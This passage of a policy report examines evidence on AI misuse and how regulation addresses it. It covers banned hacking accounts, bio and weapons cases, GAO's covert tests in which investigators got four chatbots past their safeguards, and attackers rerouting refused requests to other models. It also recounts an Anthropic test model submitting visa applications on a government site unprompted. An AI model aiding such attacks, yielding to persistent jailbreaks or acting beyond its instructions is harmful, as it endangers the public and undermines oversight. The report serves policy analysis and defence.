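The developers of the closed models would see successful misuse of their products fall by 89%, but total successful misuse would fall by only 17%. If nobody had switched to open-weight models, the total would have fallen to 14, so switching cancelled most of the benefit. If the uplift from open-weight models also rose from 5 points to 8 in the meantime, the total would be 52, which is higher than before the safeguards improved.

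The formula treats all attacks as equally harmful. For a disease or an attack on a power grid, the average harm per attack matters far more than the number of attacks.

No organisation has all of these numbers. A developer sees only the misuse it detects on its own platform. A security firm that investigates break-ins sees the victims, but often can't tell whether the intruder used AI. Switching is particularly hard to measure because it happens between companies. In Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025), OpenAI's investigator Ben Nimmo said that when attackers use several models, each company gets "just a glimpse" of their activity.

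### Hacking campaigns and banned accounts

The most detailed figures on hacking come from Anthropic. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. It gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, adding up points for how threatening the user seemed, how much the model contributed, and the actual or potential damage. The share of accounts scoring as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of that period to 56% in the second.

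Most of these users wanted help preparing for an attack. About two-thirds used Claude to develop malware, while only 54 of the 832 used it to move between machines inside a victim's network. Those 54 scored almost 10 points above the average. In the second half of the year, users asked for less help with phishing and more with tasks that usually come after a break-in, such as finding accounts on the network and copying data out.

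The rise from 33% to 56% doesn't show that misuse grew by the same amount. Guru and colleagues studied only some of the accounts Anthropic banned, those they knew enough about to classify. They also acknowledge better detection may explain part of the rise. Because the score is a sum, an account can score fairly high without harming anyone.

The share of serious cases can also rise because there are fewer minor ones. If Anthropic caught 100 serious attackers and 200 minor ones in one period, 33% would be serious. If 120 of the minor attackers then moved to another company's model, the serious share would rise to 56%, even though the number of serious attackers stayed the same.

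Counts of bans have a similar problem. Suppose that 1,000 people misuse a model in one year and the company catches 10% of them, so it bans 100. The next year only 800 people misuse it, but the company has better detection and catches 20%, so it bans 160. Bans have risen by 60% while misuse has fallen by 20%. (These figures are invented too.)

OpenAI's totals are even harder to interpret. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) counted more than 40 networks that the company had disrupted and reported since February 2024, but these included scams and government efforts to control populations as well as hacking. A network may also be either a single person or a large criminal organisation.

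Individual cases show more clearly what has changed. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (August 2025) described a large extortion operation that used Claude Code, the company's programming agent. It also described a criminal with only basic coding skills who sold AI-generated ransomware. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a suspected state-sponsored group had used Claude to carry out much of an espionage campaign autonomously. The group broke into government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries.

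*Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers cases that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It reports that criminals, activists and spies all worked in much the same way.

| Who, according to Anthropic | What they used Claude for | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| Spies linked to the Russian state | Phishing, stealing email, and rebuilding malware that security products had detected | More than 20 organisations targeted |
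| Suspected affiliates of the criminal group ShinyHunters | Finding exposed passwords and keys, stealing data for extortion | Data on about 200 customers of a single software company |
| Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates | Searching for unknown software flaws, breaking into networks | About 50 organisations targeted |
| One French-speaking activist | Breaking into political organisations and publishing personal data | 42 targets, at least 14 of them entered |
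| Russian-speaking criminals | Attacking AI companies to steal access to their models | About 30 companies in four days |

The activist's case is probably the most worrying for a government. One person broke into at least 14 organisations and used tens of millions of stolen records to build a search engine for looking up people linked to a political movement. Anthropic says none of the attacks it describes depended on an entirely new technique. The attackers used stolen passwords, known flaws and phishing, but they could hand most of the work to AI agents and attack many victims at once, which is what NIST meant by automation.

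Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, so they are not typical of misuse. Its estimates of how much AI helped the attackers are also judgements, since it had no comparison group of attackers without AI. The activist would plausibly have needed a team without AI, but nobody knows how many of the 14 break-ins would have happened anyway.

Anthropic found no hacking with its strongest models, Fable and Mythos, and says their safeguards make them much less useful for harmful hacking. But the public had little chance to misuse them, because Anthropic restored Fable only on 1 July, after the export order, and Mythos was never open to everyone. Anthropic may also have missed some misuse.

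Google's security researchers can find attacks that used another company's model because they draw on investigations by Mandiant, Google's incident response business, which works with victims. In November 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) reported that attackers had begun to deploy malware that uses AI to change its behaviour while it runs. The February 2026 edition described attackers becoming more productive at several stages of an attack, and by May the group was describing AI use on an "industrial" scale. Google also found, for the first time, an attacker with a zero-day exploit that it believes AI helped to develop. The attacker had planned to use the exploit widely, and Google thinks it may have prevented this by finding it first.

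Google and Anthropic both benefit commercially from appearing vigilant, and neither has published a rate of misuse that others can check. But they have different sources, and both describe attackers moving from asking for help with code to having agents carry out much of the operation. Hacking with AI probably hasn't fallen, since it has become so much easier. The threat reports can't show how much this has increased the total number of successful break-ins.

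A ban doesn't necessarily end an operation either. The activist ran the campaign for a month entirely on access keys stolen from Anthropic's customers. In another case, Anthropic banned a user who was designing a phone surveillance system for Mali's intelligence service, but the system ran on local models and kept working. Bans still force attackers to find new accounts, which may delay them. A government that measured success by the number of bans would miss how quickly many attackers return.

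### Evidence on weapons

Few people try to make biological or chemical weapons, so even a large change in the risk might not show up in the number of attacks for many years. The evidence comes instead from experiments, tests of safeguards, and suspicious research that companies notice on their platforms.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), a trial led by the research organisation Active Site, is one of the more informative experiments. It randomly assigned 153 novices to do laboratory work with either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. The tasks were safe but together stood in for producing a virus. About 5% of the AI group and 7% of the other group completed the core tasks, which is not a meaningful difference. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. AI made success on a typical task an estimated 1.4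 times as likely, but the range of uncertainty ran from a modest reduction to more than a doubling.

This supports the view that the need for tacit knowledge was still a barrier to amateurs in mid-2025. It is much weaker evidence about the present, because the participants used models now well over a year old. Anthropic says that its 2025 models clearly could not meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biology, and that it can no longer say this of its current models.

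Safeguards against biological misuse have improved a good deal. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compared two models released six months apart. The institute's experts needed about 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for the first and more than 7 hours for the second. Needing seven hours of expert work would stop many amateurs, but that is little work for a state or a well-funded group. UK AISI later automated the search for jailbreaks, so hours of human work may become a poor measure of a safeguard's strength.

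In September 2026 Anthropic published five cases of biological research that it found worrying, and said that to its knowledge no company had released such evidence before. The people involved were working scientists, and Anthropic does not claim that any of them meant harm. Two cases involved research that could make viruses more dangerous but could also help with vaccines or early warning of a pandemic.

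One of those two scientists exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. The safeguards on Anthropic's stronger models blocked this kind of work, so the scientist used only its weakest ones. Anthropic estimated that Claude's help was mainly clerical, such as help with data analysis and study planning. In the formula's terms, the safeguards reduced the uplift but did not stop the attempt.

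In a third case, a scientist used Claude Opus 5 to draft an entire grant application in about an hour, for research on a family of viruses that includes smallpox. The safeguards did not block it because the project aimed to weaken a virus. The other two cases concerned toxins that could become either medicines or weapons. Anthropic had designed its filters to keep well-known biological weapons away from novices, so they mostly let this research through. The company concluded that no filter can reliably tell a good purpose from a bad one in such work, and that only approved users should get the most advanced biological abilities.

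These cases show that scientists at institutions of concern will evade restrictions to get American models, but not that anyone is making a weapon. When Anthropic examined 30 days of activity linked to adversarial states' institutions, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

The evidence on conventional weapons is more direct. Anthropic described three cases in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen. The group in Yemen used Claude in place of human software engineers to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. Safeguards blocked many of its requests, but not all. The group test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and returned to Claude within hours to work out what had gone wrong. By the time Anthropic banned its accounts, the group had built simulation software that worked without Claude.

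Most of these users already had expertise and equipment, so the cases suggest that models can help professionals too. A model may not teach an engineer much, but it can still save months of programming. Anthropic has since added filters for work on explosives and other weapons. It only recently began reporting on this kind of misuse, so there is no earlier figure to compare with these six cases.

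### The covert tests by Congress's auditors

Developers cooperate in most tests of their safeguards. In spring 2026, however, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress, tested four chatbots without telling the companies. GAO released the results on 18 November as *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (GAO-27-108814).

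Senator Maggie Hassan had asked for the investigation. GAO used survey and web traffic data to choose ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026). It randomly assigned two to a scenario in which an attacker wanted to cause mass casualties with explosives, and two to a scenario involving an attack on the electrical grid.

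All four chatbots initially resisted in some way but eventually provided information that could help an attacker. Each test took less than 12 hours. The investigators combined the answers with outside sources and their own experience to produce plans, then checked the plans through research, site visits and consultations with experts. They concluded that the plans were "largely viable", though IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) reported mistakes, including inaccurate maps and a date that didn't match any scheduled event. GAO did not disclose its prompts or which chatbot gave which answers.

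The companies' monitoring was slow or hard to interpret. One company suspended the investigator's account only after testing had ended. Two others removed parts of the chat histories, but GAO couldn't tell whether this was a safeguard or an error. An attacker would have had time to copy the answers.

FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) describes the companies' replies. Anthropic objected that GAO had not compared the results with what the investigators could have found without AI, so the tests did not measure uplift. It added that the chatbots had faced different scenarios and couldn't fairly be compared. Google and SpaceXAI, which runs Grok, said their models had improved since the tests. SpaceXAI also said it treats paid American accounts like the ones GAO used as lower risk than free or foreign ones.

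OpenAI asked GAO to clarify which details came from ChatGPT and which from the investigators. It also reran the requests behind 325 responses on the newer GPT-6 Astra, which generally refused more often or gave safer answers. The new model refused the requests behind the three original responses that OpenAI had judged to fall short of its policies. GAO did not verify this test.

Anthropic is right about uplift, especially for the explosives scenario, where a chatbot probably adds less. GAO agreed that a controlled comparison would be useful, but said that measuring how much time AI saved was outside the scope of its investigation. It also accepted that it had run too few tests to draw statistical conclusions, and that the results applied only to the versions available at the time. WFTV's *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (2026) reported that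 Anthropic said it could not verify the findings. Scripps News' *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report* reported that the company asked GAO for more detail to reproduce them and perhaps improve its safeguards.

GAO did measure whether determined people with ordinary accounts could get past the safeguards, and they could on every platform. One company told GAO that of some 300 requests, about a third had received harmless answers, a third refusals and a third redirections to something safer. But an attacker can keep asking. If just 1% of requests produce a harmful answer, and each request is independent, someone who makes 300 requests has a 95% chance of getting at least one (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). A company can therefore report that its model handles 99% of dangerous requests correctly even though nearly everyone who persists gets a harmful answer.

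GAO's investigators were professionals, and a less experienced person might have needed longer or given up. But 12 hours is not much for someone planning a serious attack. Repeating the tests on current models would show whether the safeguards have improved, and adding a second group of investigators who had only a search engine would show how much the chatbots help. Hassan, who will chair the Senate's homeland security committee from January, plans early hearings on AI risks.

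### Switching to other models

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) says that attackers seldom limit themselves to one platform and may use different models at different stages of their work. Some switch models because of safeguards. In one of Anthropic's biological cases, a service gave dozens of life scientists unauthorised access to American models. After Claude refused some of their requests, the service's developers changed the software to send sensitive questions to more permissive models. Anthropic banned the accounts in May 2026, but the operators were back within days.

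In that case Claude's safeguards worked, but the scientists could still get an answer from other companies' models. Whether the safeguards made the research less dangerous depends on how good those models were, which Anthropic does not say. Anthropic told the other companies what it had found, which could reduce switching between models if they strengthened their own safeguards.

A user who wants to avoid all account checks can run an open-weight model. A Chinese military researcher who built targeting software with Claude also connected the software to a model running on an internal network. OpenAI found that China's strategy for covert online operations emphasises locally run Chinese open-weight models. But in *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), OpenAI described Chinese operators who used ChatGPT instead, and said it did not know why.

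Many attackers evidently still prefer closed models. Criminals steal and resell access to Claude, and one group spent days attacking AI companies in the hope of reaching an unreleased version. They would have little reason to do this if a free model were just as good. Some services that criminals advertise as independent AI models actually run on commercial models with their safeguards bypassed, as Google found with a product called Xanthorox. Counting the models advertised on criminal forums would therefore exaggerate how many attackers have switched away from closed models.

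The preference for closed models may not last, since open-weight models are only months behind. Safeguards on closed models probably give defenders some extra time, but they do much less to reduce misuse that needs only abilities that open-weight models already have.

Open-weight developers can limit what their models learn. Moonshot, a Chinese company that has not joined the White House promises or CAISI's testing agreements, removed cyberattack material from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released in October 2026. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%, so the removal cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement.

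Moonshot deserves some credit for accepting a lower score even though no American agency had any power over it. But the result fits UK AISI's view that hacking skill increasingly comes from general programming skill, and anyone with the weights can train the model on the missing material.

Closed models may also help make open ones more dangerous. Anthropic accuses several Chinese developers, including Moonshot and Alibaba, of covertly using Claude's answers to train their own models. It says Alibaba's effort peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts. In Anthropic's experiments, training on a strong model's answers helped another model gain dangerous biological or hacking abilities, even when few of the answers concerned those subjects. Claude's safeguards did not carry over. Anthropic competes with these companies and wants restrictions on them,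 so others should check its claims. If the claims are right, preventing this copying may reduce misuse more than further improving Claude's refusals.

According to PYMNTS's *White House Tests AI Hackers, Skips Open Models*, the White House's testing framework would exempt open-weight models. One practical argument for the exemption is that many of the strongest open-weight models come from developers in China, who would probably not take part. But the framework would then apply only to the models that attackers already find hardest to misuse.

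### How much is due to government advice

Even if misuse had clearly fallen, it would be hard to know whether voluntary guidance caused the drop. In a separate publication, GAO listed as an open question how closely generative AI systems follow existing guidance.

The strongest evidence for an effect is the repairs that OpenAI and Anthropic made after government testers found flaws in their safeguards, because these specific changes can be traced to government tests. Still, the companies' own staff or a private tester might have found the same flaws a little later.

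Anthropic attributes many of its other safeguards to its own investigations. After studying the 832 banned accounts, it expanded its detection of behaviour it associated with the most dangerous users. It also began blocking some hacking requests in real time on its most capable models, and sending riskier requests with a possible defensive purpose through a programme for verified security professionals. It added new weapons filters after the cases in Yemen, Russia and China.

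Some of these measures, such as identity checks for users of the riskiest abilities, closely match what NIST had suggested in January 2025. This doesn't show that NIST caused them. A company that has to serve both biologists and security researchers without helping attackers would probably think of checking who its users are on its own. NIST also based its draft partly on what leading developers were already doing, so the influence may have run in both directions.

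Anthropic added the stricter safeguards on Fable while the government was keeping the model off the market, so they are evidence of what compulsion can achieve rather than voluntary guidance. Whether they prevented any misuse depends on whether the original jailbreak was as serious as officials believed.

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved. No voluntary scheme required the pause, which goes further than most of what governments have asked for. It could reduce misuse of Anthropic's next models more than any filter, since people can't misuse a model they can't get. But Anthropic had already lost two models to a government order that year, so it may have acted partly to avoid another. Attackers can also still use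 older models and competitors' products.

A better test would compare companies that joined a scheme at different times, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2024 and Google DeepMind, xAI and Microsoft did in May 2026. Suppose that before May, expert testers needed an average of 2 hours to defeat the safeguards of the companies that had not yet joined and 8 hours for OpenAI's and Anthropic's. A year later, they need 10 hours and 12 hours. The newcomers' safeguards have gained 8 hours and the others' 4, so the agreements might account for the difference of 4 hours. (The figures are invented.)

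The comparison would be flawed, because the newcomers may just have been catching up and the export order against Anthropic in June frightened the whole industry. It would still be much more informative than counting bans or repairs. CAISI could already have some of the necessary data from its tests, but it doesn't publish them. GAO didn't name the chatbots, so no one can use its results this way.

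## Binding rules on AI developers and their effects so far

Frontier developers face binding rules on misuse in the European Union and California, and New York's take effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois has also passed a law, but most of it applies only from 2028. All four laws require the largest developers to assess the dangers of their models, document how they are addressing them, and report serious incidents. None specifies how capable a model must be at hacking or weapons design before its developer has to withhold it. The United States has no equivalent federal law.

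### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. Every provider must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. The Act sets further rules for models with "systemic risk", its term for a danger of large-scale harm from the most advanced models. Their providers must evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and secure both the model and the hardware it runs on, as the certification company Nemko explains. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in the American state laws.

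The risks include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents and "cyber offence", according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*. The Act therefore covers both subjects that voluntary guidance focuses on.

The European Commission's AI Office enforces these duties, but for the first year it could not investigate or fine anyone. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, test a model itself, order a company to fix a problem, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that in serious cases the office can also restrict a model's availability in the EU. A company that obstructed an AI Office evaluation would risk a fine, although it could turn away CAISI's testers without breaking any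 law.

The EU has since amended the Act through the AI Omnibus. This package postponed the rules for "high-risk" uses of AI to December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The postponement does not directly affect the AI Office's powers over providers of general-purpose models, as Lawfare's *How Much Power does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* pointed out while the EU was still negotiating the package.

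### The code of practice

The Act's duties are broad, so the European Commission released a code of practice in July 2025 that describes how to meet them. Its chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Companies can choose whether to sign. Those that don't must show in some other way that they comply, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. Signatories can expect less scrutiny and smaller fines, Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*. The Trump administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign.

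Kroet (2025) reported that about 26 companies were among the first to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The European Commission lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral AI among the signatories. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and described the rest of the code as "overreach". Meta refused to sign any of it, saying that Europe was heading "down the wrong path". TechInformed noted that no Chinese developer was on the first list.

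Meta did not sign the code, but it had signed the White House promises of 2023 and the Seoul commitments of 2024, so it does not object to voluntary commitments in general. The code is more detailed than either, and a regulator can use it to judge what a company has done. It also covers copyright, which is unrelated to misuse. But Meta could have signed only the safety chapter, as xAI did, which suggests that copyright was not its only objection. Meta must still comply with the Act.

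### The first requests for information

The AI Office first used its new powers within a month. It sent formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, or on 29 August, according to Mondaq. (Mätzler is a lawyer who represents AI providers in the EU.)

In some of the requests, which concerned safety and security, the Commission asked how companies protect their models, whether independent outsiders evaluate them, and how the companies monitor use after release. The Commission has not named the recipients, but one of its vice-presidents, Henna Virkkunen, reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the world's most advanced models. Other requests went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data.

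The questions about monitoring are especially relevant to misuse, and American guidance on monitoring is weak. However, the answers go to the AI Office, which has not published any. A request is not a finding that a company broke the law, and no fine under these rules seems to have followed yet.

The AI Office may struggle to check the answers. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when enforcement began. The think tank Pour Demain recommended having at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. But a scientific panel of 60 independent experts helps the office, which has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers.

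It also faces political pressure. After Brussels announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened that it would pay "a very big price". Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, quotes Chloé Touzet of the nonprofit SaferAI, who expected the first three to six months of enforcement to set the tone for years. Four months have passed, and the requests for information are the only publicly known formal action on general-purpose models.

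### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Frontier developers are "large", and have extra duties, if they and their affiliates together had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

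California's SB-53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and review it every year. According to Mondaq's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements For Developers*, the framework must describe, among other things, the company's thresholds for catastrophic risk, its safeguards, its use of outside evaluators, and its protection of unreleased model weights. If the company materially changes the framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days.

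Every frontier developer must publish a report when it releases a new model, and a large developer's report must include the results of its risk assessments. Large developers also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from using their models internally, normally every three months. These summaries are confidential, according to Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence*.

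California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act gives all frontier developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer (National Law Review, *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks*, 2026). The law also protects certain employees who report dangers.

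SB 53 gives legal force to the kind of framework that companies promised at Seoul, but each company still sets its own limits and can loosen them. The law would still have allowed OpenAI to loosen its framework as it did in 2025, as long as it published and explained the change.

An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required outside audits, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it after the technology industry objected. SB 53 left audits out. In September 2026 Newsom signed two laws that regulate AI auditors, SB 813 and AB 1405. They bar an auditor from reviewing its own earlier work or having an interest that would probably impair its judgement. Developers don't have to hire an auditor, though an audit may reduce their legal liability if their AI causes harm, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. Nine days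 later, Newsom ordered officials to bring some of the deadlines forward by about a year and to consider stationing approved auditors inside frontier companies.

### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act is similar to California's SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026. The amendment brought the act closer to SB 53 by adopting California's thresholds for computing power and revenue, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*. Large developers must publish a framework and follow it, and every frontier developer must report on new models.

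New York has stricter incident reporting rules than California. A developer in New York must report an incident within 72 hours of having enough facts for a reasonable belief that it occurred. California allows 15 days from when the developer "discovers" the incident, a word its law does not define. Both states shorten the deadline to 24 hours when lives are at risk.

Large developers operating in New York must also register with a new state office, DIGIT, by 1 January 2027. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, and the state can charge $1,000 a day for certain filing failures, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*.

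DIGIT has had little time to prepare. It made its first full-time hire only in September (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). A new centre at Binghamton University has $55 million in funding. It will evaluate advanced AI systems and help DIGIT review the companies' frameworks, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. The attorney general announced a separate AI enforcement unit in November.

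Illinois adds compulsory outside audits. Hunton's *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law* explains that SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026, requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028 and publish a redacted summary of the auditor's report. From January 2027, the law requires disclosure statements about a company's ownership and contacts. From the same date, it bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk, according to National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*. The other main duties start in 2028.

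### Misuse that the state laws leave out

California and New York both define catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes property losses above $1 billion. The model must also contribute in a particular way, such as by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or by carrying out a cyberattack without human oversight.

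The oversight condition leaves out many cases of hacking. A criminal who directs a model step by step is a human overseeing it, so the attack might not count even if it caused enormous damage. Most attacks are also far too small to count. The activist who used Claude to break into at least 14 organisations caused nowhere near $1 billion of damage, as far as anyone knows.

Reporting duties are narrower still, because they mostly apply after harm has occurred. If a chemist got past a model's safeguards and obtained instructions for a nerve agent, but never made it, the developer would probably not have to tell California. The state would learn much more about misuse from reports of failed safeguards than from reports of catastrophes, which would become public anyway.

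### The October demand for incident reports

On 8 October 2026, Anthropic told the US State Department that one of its test models had submitted 20 visa applications through a public form on the department's website, one in May and 19 in August. The department had not processed any of them, and an official said the model had not compromised the department's systems. The next day, Anthropic published a report on several such incidents without naming the websites.

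The White House's Super Intelligence Force, which Trump had set up on 4 October, responded on 9 October in a statement to Axios. It said AI companies had to disclose and fix security incidents involving their models, and called this a national security obligation, not a voluntary step. *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026) reported that the statement named no penalty or means of enforcement. The task force's leaders also warned companies that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated".

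The task force does not appear to have cited a law that gives it this power. Mark and Scher (2025) argue in *Governing AI R&D* that federal agencies would need new legislation before they could restrict AI models. They rely mainly on the major questions doctrine, under which American courts expect clear permission from Congress for decisions of great economic or political importance. They were writing about licences for models, which are a much larger burden than a duty to report incidents, but a task force can't create even a small legal duty just by announcing it.

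The Defense Production Act, which lets the government collect information from industries important to national defence, might support a binding rule. The Commerce Department relied on it in September 2024 when it proposed a rule that, according to TechTarget's *U.S. begins rulemaking for AI developers on riskiest models*, would have required leading developers to report the results of tests of whether their models could help with cyberattacks or weapons. The department asked for public comments, and the rule seems never to have become final. The Trump administration could try something similar, but it has not said that the October demand rests on the Act.

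Officials soon sounded less certain that reporting was already compulsory. Stan (2026) reported in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the task force discussed no new laws or rules at its first official meeting on 15 October. Jay Clayton, who leads it, said two days later that "the American people want to know the government is the cop on the beat", but MeriTalk reported that the task force was still considering mandatory reporting. Its recommendations are due in February 2027.

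In practice, the demand is voluntary guidance backed by a threat. Companies have good reason to comply because the administration used export controls to take two of Anthropic's models offline in June.

The visa applications were not misuse, because nobody had told the model to submit them. But Emil Michael, the defence undersecretary designing the reporting system, is supposed to include early warnings of jailbreaks in it, as well as of hacks and breaches. If companies reported jailbreaks promptly, the federal government would learn more about misuse than California is likely to learn from SB 53.

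### Voluntary and binding instruments compared

| Instrument | Who is covered | What it requires | Who checks | Cost of refusing | What becomes public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST misuse guidance | Any developer that chooses to follow it | Nothing | Nobody | None | Whatever the company publishes |
| CAISI testing agreements | Five companies | Access for testers, by consent | CAISI | No legal penalty | Very little |
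| Executive Order 14409 | Models above a classified hacking threshold | Nothing, but invites up to 30 days of early access | Federal agencies | No penalty in the order | Very little |
| White House accord, 2026 | Six companies | Internal controls and outside audits, by promise | An auditor the company hires | No penalty in the accord | No duty to publish |
| October 2026 demand | All AI companies, according to the White House | Reporting and fixing incidents | Super Intelligence Force | None named | No duty to publish |
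| EU AI Act | Providers of models with systemic risk on the EU market | Evaluation, risk reduction, security, incident reports | AI Office, which can test the model itself | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover | Training data summary |
| California SB 53 | Developers above 10^26 operations, with more duties above $500 million in revenue | Framework, model reports, incident reports within 15 days | Attorney general, if a breach comes to light | Up to $1 million per violation | Frameworks and model reports |
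| New York RAISE Act, from 2027 | As in California, for models with a connection to New York | As in California, but incident reports within 72 hours, and registration | DIGIT and the attorney general | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | Frameworks and model reports |

The binding rules are less demanding than the voluntary testing agreements on access to models. The agreements give government experts access to a model before its release, which neither California nor New York requires. The state laws mainly concern documents, and a company can comply with them without ever giving officials access to its model.

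### What the rules have changed so far

Nobody appears to have published evidence that any of these laws has reduced misuse. The available evidence is mixed and covers only paperwork.

The EU's experience with training data summaries shows that a legal duty may achieve little until someone enforces it. The duty to publish the summaries applied from August 2025, but a year later more than 30 companies had neither published them nor taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. If most of these companies publish now that they face fines, that will be good evidence that enforcement works, although the summaries have little to do with misuse.

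SB 53's added effect is harder to identify. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had published safety frameworks before it took effect. The law probably made those frameworks harder to abandon, and it requires any large developer without one to write one. California does not seem to have announced any penalties, or how many incidents companies have reported. Its emergency office is due to start publishing anonymised summaries of the reports in 2027. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, said in February that it was too soon to judge it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026).

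The laws have not yet made governments the first to hear about serious incidents. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament as a member, complained that the EU had found out from a company blog post, according to the news report *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026). This doesn't prove that OpenAI broke the Act, since the break-in may not have met the Act's definition of a serious incident. California's SB 53 was also in force when Anthropic's model submitted the visa applications, but they probably fell below its threshold too, because nobody was hurt.

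GAO's covert testers got past the safeguards of all four chatbots when SB 53 was in force and the EU's duties had applied for months, so the tests give no sign that these rules have greatly reduced misuse. But the AI Office could not yet fine anyone, and SB 53 doesn't set a minimum strength for safeguards, so the tests are weak evidence of what a law with stronger requirements could do.

### What binding rules can add

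Binding rules cover even companies that would not volunteer. Meta refused to sign the European code and Microsoft did not sign the September accord, but neither can opt out of the AI Act. Binding rules also reduce free-riding, because a company that spends money on safeguards knows its competitors face the same duties. State laws can have these effects nationally. Illinois lawmakers estimated that California, New York and Illinois together make up about 40% of the American AI market, according to WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026). A developer is unlikely to give up that market, or to write a separate safety framework for the other 47 states.

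Rules can also let regulators check a company's claims without its consent. The AI Office can demand documents and, if these are inadequate, test the model, so a company that exaggerates its safeguards risks being found out. California has no such power, and its attorney general may depend on whistleblowers to learn that a company has ignored its own framework.

Governments can drop a request more easily than a law. The Trump administration quickly dropped President Biden's AI order and renegotiated CAISI's testing agreements, but it could not have repealed SB 53 in the same way. Laws can change too. The EU postponed its high-risk rules, and New York rewrote the RAISE Act before anyone had to obey it.

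### What binding rules may miss

A law's durability is a disadvantage when the technology changes. All three states use 10^26 training operations as their threshold, so their laws would not cover a smaller model that was unusually good at biology. The NSA can move its classified hacking threshold whenever models improve, but a state legislature has to pass an amendment to change its threshold. Mark and Scher also think normal federal rulemaking may be too slow for AI.

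Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes independent verification, proposes that Congress set a general standard and let licensed private organisations compete to develop the tests. The government could revoke the licence of an organisation whose work proved unreliable. This arrangement should let the tests change faster than a statute could. But developers would presumably choose among these organisations, so the government would have to stop the organisations from competing to be the most lenient.

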